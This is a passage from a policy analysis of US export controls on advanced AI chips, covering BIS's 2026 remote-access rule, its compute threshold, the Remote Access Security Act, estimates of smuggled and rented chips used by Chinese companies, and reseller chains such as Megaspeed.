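While Congress was still debating those bills, BIS issued its own rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the remote-access rule. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

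### Why renting was not exporting

In reply to a letter in January 2009, BIS said that the export regulations didn't apply to a cloud computing service itself, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer (BIS, 2009). The provider therefore had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality. But sending controlled software to the customer would still be an export, and an American provider needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons.

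BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to foreign customers who use software on an American server without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that BIS wrote these letters to answer questions about particular facts and never intended them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

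The gap became important when the US began restricting AI chips. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even if the company is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied. A Shenzhen company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy 1,000 H100s, but it could usually rent them from a Malaysian firm without one.

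BIS had already started to address this through individual licenses. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), some applicants for chip licenses must show that the buyer will use rigorous customer verification to keep out unauthorized remote users. They must also list remote users who are located, or have an ultimate parent, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. These conditions didn't apply to chips that companies could export without a license.

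### Controlling what the chips are for

The new rule controls a chip's *end use* (in a new § 744.24) but doesn't declare that renting out a chip is an export. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau ("covered customers" below). BIS will judge applications case by case. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

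The control still applies after the first sale. Suppose a Malaysian firm imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary. The chips haven't moved, but their end use has changed, which makes the rental an in-country transfer under the export regulations. The Malaysian firm would need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, it would need one even if it had no part in the original export.

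Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement either. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but companies can't use that exemption here.

### What 12 million units of TPP amounts to

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate *total processing performance* (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. To find a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

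989 × 16 = 15,824

A data center could provide covered customers with up to 758 H100s without exceeding the threshold (12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758.3). Nvidia's newer B200 reaches the threshold with fewer than half as many chips.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Most chips allowed without exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 333 |

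These are Nvidia's speeds for ordinary calculations. The company also advertises speeds twice as high for data in which the chip can skip many of the zeros, but the export rules don't count those higher speeds.

TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how much computing they do over a contract. If 758 H100s ran at full speed for a year, they could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> 16-bit operations, roughly a quarter of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. So the rule covers rentals too small to train the largest models in a reasonable time. This fits its stated purpose of limiting computing power for running advanced models as well as training them. The Kuala Lumpur start-up's order of 4,000 H100s would be more than five times the rule's threshold, but that would matter only if the start-up had a parent in China or another covered country.

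The rule counts the chips in *linked data centers* together, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting them among these sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider rents a covered customer 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in a linked data center in Jakarta, the total is 1,000 and the provider needs a license.

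If the customer instead rented 500 chips from each of two unconnected providers, each rental would apparently fall below the threshold. Splitting the chips this way would slow training but would matter much less for running finished models. Export law separately forbids transactions meant to evade the rules, but BIS would first have to discover that the same customer was behind both rentals.

The threshold could apply to each covered customer separately or to all of them combined. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data center. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as computing power for "companies", which suggests adding the two rentals together, while Wiley's summary refers to power for "an entity", which suggests counting them separately. The word "aggregate" fits the combined reading better, and a cautious provider would add the rentals together.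 Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how BIS sets the threshold and adds up computing power toward it, and that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for covered customers separate.

### What a data center has to know

A company needs a license under § 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use when it makes the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable. Suppose a distributor sells 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian data center that has publicly announced a Beijing AI company as its main customer. The distributor can't claim ignorance just because the AI company's name isn't on the purchase order. But if the distributor sells the chips without knowledge of a restricted use and the data center signs that customer a year later, the data center is the one that needs a license.

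Data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether people or companies in Country Group D:5 or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) had already advised chip exporters to find a buyer's ultimate beneficial owners. The new rule requires similar checks on customers who rent chips. In 2009, BIS told cloud providers they didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality, but a foreign data center now takes a serious legal risk if it rents out thousands of chips without finding out who owns the customer.

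The nationality of a company's staff doesn't determine whether it is a covered customer. A Danish company doesn't become one by employing a Chinese engineer, but a Malaysian company run entirely by Malaysians does if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. A minority stake is harder to judge. If a Shenzhen investor owns 20% of the Kuala Lumpur start-up, the data center should find that out, but the stake alone probably doesn't make the start-up's ultimate parent Chinese.

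A small rental doesn't by itself require a license, even when the provider knows everything about it. If the Danish weather service gave its password to the Shenzhen forecasting company, the Singapore firm would be giving a Chinese company indirect access to its server. But a server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, or 1% of the threshold. Unless other covered customers accounted for the other 99%, the firm wouldn't need a license under § 744.24.

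### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts in a user's social media feed. BIS says it exempted them because they don't pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI.

The exemption covers some large Chinese internet companies, but it depends on what the computing is for, which is the hardest thing for a provider to check. ByteDance, for example, runs recommender systems in its video apps and also develops large AI models. If it rented 5,000 chips for recommendations, it could try to train a language model on some of them at night. A contract could limit the chips to recommendations, but a customer's written promise is much weaker evidence than sudden changes in network traffic, which might give the provider a reason to ask questions.

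### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered customers before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a license. They must obtain the license by then, not just apply for it, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions".

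That threat is serious for a data center that plans to buy new chips every year, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs, at least until those chips wear out or become obsolete.

The legal basis is also less clear for these older arrangements than for new ones. If a Malaysian firm signs a Chinese customer in 2027, BIS can cite a change in the chips' end use. But if the firm has had the same customer on the same chips since 2025, it is hard to identify a new export, reexport or transfer that would require a license. This may be why BIS threatens to restrict future shipments.

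Morrison Foerster's doubts about BIS's claims concern this kind of earlier deployment. A data center could point to the 2009 letter, under which the service it sold was not subject to the export regulations. It could also point to the May 2026 guidance, in which BIS told genuine data center operators that the guidance itself didn't require them to stop using their chips "until further notice". Neither is a complete defense. The 2009 letter was about the service, so a company that knowingly bought chips for a Chinese parent could still have broken the separate rule on supplying such companies.

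### Licenses for five more countries

The second main requirement is the new license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, regardless of who will rent them. It also covers transfers within these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The rule restored license requirements for two other groups of countries, D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

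Chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the requirement for the five countries, subject to reporting. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover the end-use control, so an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia still has to find out who its customers are. The table shows how the two requirements would apply to supplying 1,000 H100s for each rental.

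| Data center | Customer renting all 1,000 H100s | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company's, in Malaysia | Danish company | No, with reports | No |
| American company's, in Malaysia | Shenzhen company's subsidiary | No, with reports | Yes |
| Malaysian company's, in Malaysia | Danish company | Yes | No |
| Danish company's, in Denmark | Shenzhen company's subsidiary | No | Yes |
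| American company's, in Texas | Shenzhen company's subsidiary | No | Apparently not |

Commerce also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond by imposing import restrictions or new license requirements on the country, or by adding companies involved in the evasion to the Entity List. The threat of these penalties gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to help. BIS needs that help because it can't easily inspect a foreign company's customer records by itself.

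### Chips bought and rented out inside the United States

BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", but its description of § 744.24 refers to data centers "wherever located", which, taken alone, would include those in the United States.

But the license requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Buying a chip and installing it in Texas is none of these, because the chip hasn't left the country, and reexports and in-country transfers happen only abroad. The requirement could then apply only if the customer's remote access counted as an export. BIS rejected that view in 2009, and Wiley doesn't read the new rule as entirely reversing it. So the rule apparently doesn't cover chips that a company buys and rents out within the United States.

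Although the rule is about Chinese access to American computing power, the Shenzhen company's subsidiary could rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a license under § 744.24, while the same rental in Johor would require one. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar praised the rule for closing loopholes, but it mainly closes the loophole for chips located abroad.

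The domestic part gives less reason to worry. American investigators can demand records from a company in Texas much more easily than from one in Johor, and Treasury sanctions and the older restrictions on knowingly helping with weapons still apply. But investigators would need a reason to look, and BIS never finalized its 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

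### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, could close the domestic gap. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Latham & Watkins reported in March 2026 that the new bill and a Senate version from Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden were waiting for action in the Senate Banking Committee.

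The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its main powers, by adding remote access to the activities the government can control and license. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Controlled items include everything in the United States that falls under the export regulations, so the definition would cover the H100s in Texas.

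In some ways this is much broader than the November rule. It covers any foreign person, not just companies tied to certain countries, and it isn't limited to AI chips or large amounts of computing power. It also covers "reckless" and "negligent" access, while the rule requires knowledge. Those words describe the foreign person's access, so it isn't obvious how they would apply to a careless cloud provider.

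The bill would require BIS to write rules specifying which items and customers need a license. Those rules could be narrow, and the bill would not ban or require a license for anything by itself. The Senate version lists some uses that concern its sponsors, such as training AI models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology expects carrying out the law would require more customer verification. American providers would then have to ask the questions that foreign data centers must ask now.

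### Did BIS already have the authority?

When McCormick introduced the Senate bill in December 2025, he argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone trained AI models by remotely using advanced chips under US jurisdiction. Less than a year later, BIS began requiring licenses for some of this activity without the bill, and a company challenging the rule in court could quote him to argue that BIS lacked the authority to do so.

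BIS would probably answer that it is licensing the movement and use of chips, which Congress has already allowed it to control, and not the cloud service. The rule calls the new requirement "a logical extension" of the existing limits on supplying chips to Chinese-owned companies. That argument is strong when someone ships new chips to a data center for a Chinese customer. It is weaker when the chips were already there and only the rental contract is new, and weakest for older contracts that haven't changed.

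A challenge to how BIS issued the rule looks less likely to succeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to skip the usual notice and comment period. That Act exempts most export rules from the ordinary procedures for federal regulations.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written its text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Their authorship doesn't make the rule invalid, but BIS's licensing officers must now interpret terms that other agencies wrote, such as "linked data centers." Companies can submit comments asking BIS to clarify or change these terms until January 19, 2027, a little over four weeks before existing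 providers must have their licenses.

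## Which chips and which users does each method reach?

The remote-access rule does little about smugglers who ship servers to Shenzhen. If a Shenzhen company rents servers in Johor instead, the Chip Security Act would do little about it. How much each measure could achieve therefore depends on how much of their computing power Chinese companies get from smuggled servers and how much they rent abroad.

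### What each method would report

The table compares four chips, assuming that each method works as designed and nobody has defeated it. A "prohibited" customer is one that the provider can't legally serve without a license it doesn't have.

| The chip | Location verification | On-chip licensing | Customer verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lawful owner uses it at the declared site | The chip is near that site | The license is valid | Nothing, as there is no customer |
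| A smuggler has taken it to a prohibited country | The reply is too slow, or none comes | The license is valid until the allowance runs out | Nothing |
| A provider at a permitted site rents it to a prohibited customer | The chip is near that site | The license is valid | The customer's name and ultimate parent, unless a front company hides them |
| A firm owns it and lets nobody else use it | The chip is near that site | The license is valid, under whatever name the firm gave | Nothing, as there is no customer |

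False alarms are a serious problem for location checks because most chips are with their lawful owners. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 chips are smuggled, and slow connections cause 5% of the other 970 to fail a location check. Nearly 50 lawfully owned chips would then fail for every 30 chips that are smuggled.

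Customer verification misses smuggled chips, because a cloud provider that cooperates with the US checks only the people who want to rent its own chips. A smuggled chip in China may also be rented out, but by a Chinese company with no reason to run American checks. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) gives a possible example. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, which got them from a firm owned by an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

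A provider's customer records could give at most indirect evidence of smuggling. If a Malaysian provider bought 10,000 chips but has billed customers for only 4,000, the other 6,000 may be idle or in China, and an inspector would have a reason to visit.

The hardware methods would also do little about chips already in China, because their owners could refuse to install firmware that answers pings or requests licenses. But if honest owners installed the firmware, investigators could list the chips that never responded and question the companies that first bought them.

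Renting out a chip changes neither its location nor its license, so a rented chip would pass both hardware checks. The signature on its reply to a landmark identifies the chip but not who is logged in. Only the customer check can reveal who is using the chip, and it may fail if the user rents through a reseller.

**Companies that use their own chips**

None of the methods can distinguish an honest owner from one that hides who controls it. Much of the world's AI computing power belongs to companies that use at least part of it themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of it. All but Meta are major cloud companies, but they rent out only part of what they own.

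Those companies aren't the target of the export controls, but a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary is. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies may have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licenses. If a subsidiary used the chips in its own building, they would pass every location check, and no compute provider would be involved to check who owned the subsidiary. The chip seller would have had the best chance to ask about the owner.

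A Chinese company can also own chips in the United States. It can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) reports that CBS News identified two Chinese-owned companies in California that were buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. Location checks on exported chips wouldn't cover chips in the United States, and a company using its own chips has no cloud provider to verify it.

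### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is close to the median of 466,000 chips in Isabel Juniewicz's calculation for Epoch AI, which has a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

Juniewicz estimated the total in two ways:

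- *From the supply side*, Juniewicz added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, which came to about 157,000. Juniewicz then adjusted for false allegations, for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody had detected.
- *From the market side*, Juniewicz multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the model assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, who each sell somewhere between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that bypass these sellers.

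Researchers compare chip models in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the computing power of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, and a B200 counts as about 2.5. The supply-side method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the market method about 700,000. These results are reasonably close, but they aren't fully independent because both methods use some of the same cases as evidence. Juniewicz's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

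The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is hidden. Based on the 157,000 alleged chips, the total would be 314,000 if 50% is hidden and 1.57 million if 90% is. Juniewicz assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, with a median of 25%. That guess draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

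The count of alleged chips is also uncertain. More than four-fifths of it comes from about 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case and 50,000 that Nvidia couldn't find when it audited Megaspeed. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If so, the count would fall by nearly a third. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that one network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Juniewicz may have already counted some of these.

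Two other estimates are similar but use some of the same evidence. In a report for CNAS (2025), Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Juniewicz's market method builds on theirs. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria also started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Super Micro indictment alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

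In a higher estimate from SemiAnalysis, Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at 1 kilowatt each. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, the total would be 750,000, which is within Juniewicz's range.

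Much of the evidence behind the SemiAnalysis figure is private, but Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics. The average server in the relevant trade from Malaysia and Indonesia costs $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues value suspicious shipments at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Licensed sales would explain only part of that. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US began allowing their sale in December 2025. At eight chips and $400,000 per server, those would be worth $2 billion.

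### Universities, shipping routes and the Super Micro case

Kondi looked for individual transactions instead of estimating a total. From Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records, the C4ADS study identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users:

- **Direct purchases.** Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without the usual credentials supplied them as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to China's government and defense industry.
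- **Shipments through third countries.** Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- **Hidden ownership.** The example is Megaspeed, the Singapore importer described earlier, which brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025.

The study's findings are better evidence of how chips reach China than of how many arrive. The university purchases and the fifty shipments add up to about $15 million, less than 1% of the amount in the Super Micro case. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem, because the government records cover only six months and the study counts only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

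The largest smuggling case so far is the Super Micro prosecution. According to the Washington Examiner, the Justice Department unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026, and one of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a front company bought $2.5 billion of servers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and more generally that the front company diverted most of the servers it ordered. Juniewicz therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth went to China.

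A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received the servers. Grunewald points out that running them would have required more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The seller could have noticed this problem by asking where the buyer planned to run them.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Renting is harder to measure because, until November 2026, it was usually legal and nobody had to report it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was still trying to map how Chinese companies rented the chips overseas. *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that BIS gave no figure for the amount of rented computing when it announced its rule. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of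 their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

Some individual deals are public. The figures for Tencent and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, come from Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, and those for ByteDance come from TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. The last column compares each deal with the rule's threshold as if all the chips were B200s.

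| Chinese company | Provider or location | Chips | Multiple of the November threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 | 7 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 45 |
| ByteDance | Malaysian cloud company Aolani | About 36,000 | 108 |

The ByteDance deployment cost $2.5 billion, the same amount as in the Super Micro indictment, but Nvidia confirmed that the deployment complied with the export controls then in force. All three deals are far above the new threshold, so the data centers would need licenses to continue them past February 17, 2027.

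Zakaria estimated the total by assigning a range of possible sizes to each known project, adding allowances for data centers in other regions and for undiscovered deals, and running a simulation. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The total includes dedicated clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so they may own and use some of this computing power themselves.

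*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower limit comes from reported rentals, and the upper limit is King's estimate of all the computing power available to rent commercially worldwide. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit if the reports are accurate.

| Source | What it estimates | Central estimate | Range |
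|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |
| Epoch AI | The same, by computing power | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled computing power through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Computing power used remotely | 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
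| King | Computing power rented through the cloud | About 670,000 H100-equivalents | 670,000 to 9 million |

By Zakaria's central estimates, Chinese companies use more than twice as much computing power remotely as they get from smuggled chips. But Juniewicz's estimate for smuggling and King's for renting are almost equal, so the evidence doesn't firmly establish which is larger.

Zakaria estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with about 16% coming from smuggled chips and 36% from chips used remotely. The other 48% comes from chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made themselves, which neither smuggling controls nor checks on foreign cloud customers would affect. Grunewald similarly thinks that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half the total. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million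 by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI models require. His estimate supports Zakaria's total but not the breakdown, because a model requires the same computing power wherever the chips are.

Analysts also disagree about how useful the remote chips are. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of the communication delay. But the delay between a developer in Beijing and a data center in Johor matters little if all the chips used for training are in Johor. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

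### If smuggling gives way to renting, or the reverse

Early in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology called remote access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. If location checks made smuggling harder while renting stayed easy, more Chinese companies would probably rent. Fewer chips would then fail the location checks, and officials might conclude that the controls were working even if Chinese companies had as much computing power as before. Officials would need information from customer checks to find out whether they did.

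Recent policy pushes the other way. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that even before the November rule, Nvidia was requiring partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million. After the rule came out, some sellers of Nvidia chips refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

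High black-market prices could mean that companies that can't rent chips are trying to buy smuggled ones, though a shortage of smuggled chips would also raise prices. If a quarter of the remote computing power in Zakaria's estimate moved to smuggled chips, the smuggled total would rise from 452,000 to about 709,000 H100-equivalents, and the remote total would fall to about 770,000. Location checks would then cover more of the problem and customer checks less.

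The move would also be hard to reverse. Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the US is better off when Chinese AI companies rent, because it can monitor what they do and cut them off almost instantly. This is a good argument for renting over smuggling, but they assume more monitoring than the evidence shows. The US was still mapping the rentals in August 2026, so it could hardly have been watching these customers closely. Tan notes that US surveillance law lets the government collect information on foreigners from US cloud providers, but much of the renting is from Asian companies.

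Not every canceled rental would lead to smuggling. A company that rents chips in Johor can't replace them with smuggled ones unless it finds a building and electricity in China. Zakaria also notes that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips. Some companies will use Chinese chips instead, or train fewer models. Crawford cites a Reuters report that the new limits could delay some Chinese model releases.

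The Chinese government's decisions could matter as much as the US government's. According to another Reuters report that Crawford cites, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China hadn't approved large-scale imports. Their computing power is close to Juniewicz's estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If China let them in, its companies would have less reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

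## What happens to customer checks when computing power is resold?

A customer check identifies the company that signs the contract, which may not be the company that uses the chips. Suppose a data center in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a cloud firm in Bangkok. The firm has Thai owners and a real business, so it passes the check. It rents the chips to an agency in Singapore, which also passes, and the agency rents them to a company in Shenzhen. If the Bangkok firm never asked who the agency's customers were, nobody has lied, but only the agency knows who uses the chips. The data center may not even know that the agency exists.

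### Who signs, who runs the machine and who knows the user

Several common arrangements put another company between the user and the chips. Most of them have ordinary commercial purposes.

| Arrangement | Who signs the contract with the user | Who controls the machine | Who could identify the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The reseller | The original provider | The reseller |
| Sublease of time a customer no longer needs | The first customer | The original provider | The first customer |
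| Colocation | The tenant that owns the servers | The tenant | The tenant, but usually not the landlord |
| Cluster that one firm manages for another | The owner or the manager | The manager | The manager's engineers, who set up the accounts |
| Broker | Usually the provider | The provider | The provider, and often the broker |
| Marketplace of small hosts | Usually the marketplace | The host | The marketplace, if it asks |

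A sublease can begin innocently. If the Kuala Lumpur start-up finished training after 60 of its 90 days, it might rent out the last 30 to recover some of the cost. The provider's file would still describe a company training a model for Southeast Asian languages. A broker doesn't hide the user from the provider as long as the user signs with the provider directly, but a broker that signs in its own name is really a reseller.

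Marketplaces usually know the least about their customers. On Vast.ai, hosts ranging from hobbyists to data centers list their machines, and customers prepay by card or cryptocurrency. The host generally sees the software an account runs, but not the customer's name. Akash, a marketplace built on a blockchain, identifies customers by cryptocurrency wallets, which people can create without giving a name. Investigators can trace a card payment to a bank that knows the cardholder, but they may not be able to link a wallet to anyone. SF Compute trades time on larger clusters and lets buyers sell hours they don't need, so the user can change partway through a rental.

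### Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Alibaba

The best-documented chain involves Megaspeed, a Singapore importer of Nvidia hardware. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), the company began in 2015 as 7Road International, changed its name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Alice Huang, who controlled Megaspeed, transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore company, in late 2023. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in several countries, including Speedmatrix in Malaysia.

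US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

Reuters then obtained internal Megaspeed records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) cautions that the total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The records describe a chain like this:

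1. Aivres, a California server maker, agreed to sell servers to Speedmatrix. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023.
2. Speedmatrix and its affiliates arranged space in other companies' data centers.
3. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies signed about $300 million of cloud-service agreements with each other.
4. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, reserved computing power.

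In July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Megaspeed subsidiary placed one of its largest orders with Aivres, $804 million for 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If Aivres delivered them, Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed did not keep its chips from the subsidiary.

Some of the purchases closely match what Apex reserved. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and an Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules. Another agreement among the Alibaba entries adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second). Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300 chips at 180 petaflops in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If each of the 249 modules is a rack, as their price of about $3.2 million each suggests, their combined capacity is exactly 44,820 petaflops. This capacity is roughly 60 times the remote-access rule's threshold.

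These matches suggest that Speedmatrix was buying hardware for Alibaba's use, but they don't prove it. Reuters couldn't establish which orders the companies fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained any export licenses the deals required. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) adds that the documents don't show hardware reaching China or whether Chinese companies used it remotely.

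The financial terms also make it harder to say who really owned the servers. Apex's refundable deposits came to about $3.4 million per system, while Speedmatrix agreed to pay about $3.8 million for each GB300 module with its extra components. If the systems were similar, the deposits covered most of the hardware's price. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix also pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry, but a customer that advances most of the price and has a claim on the owner's assets has more power over the servers than an ordinary renter. US rules already restricted shipments of chips that someone else acquired on a Chinese company's behalf, so the difference between renting and buying through an intermediary could matter legally.

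*Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. Megaspeed's records include a seven-year agreement with a YTL company for 96 megawatts of capacity, which could power about 48,000 chips at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

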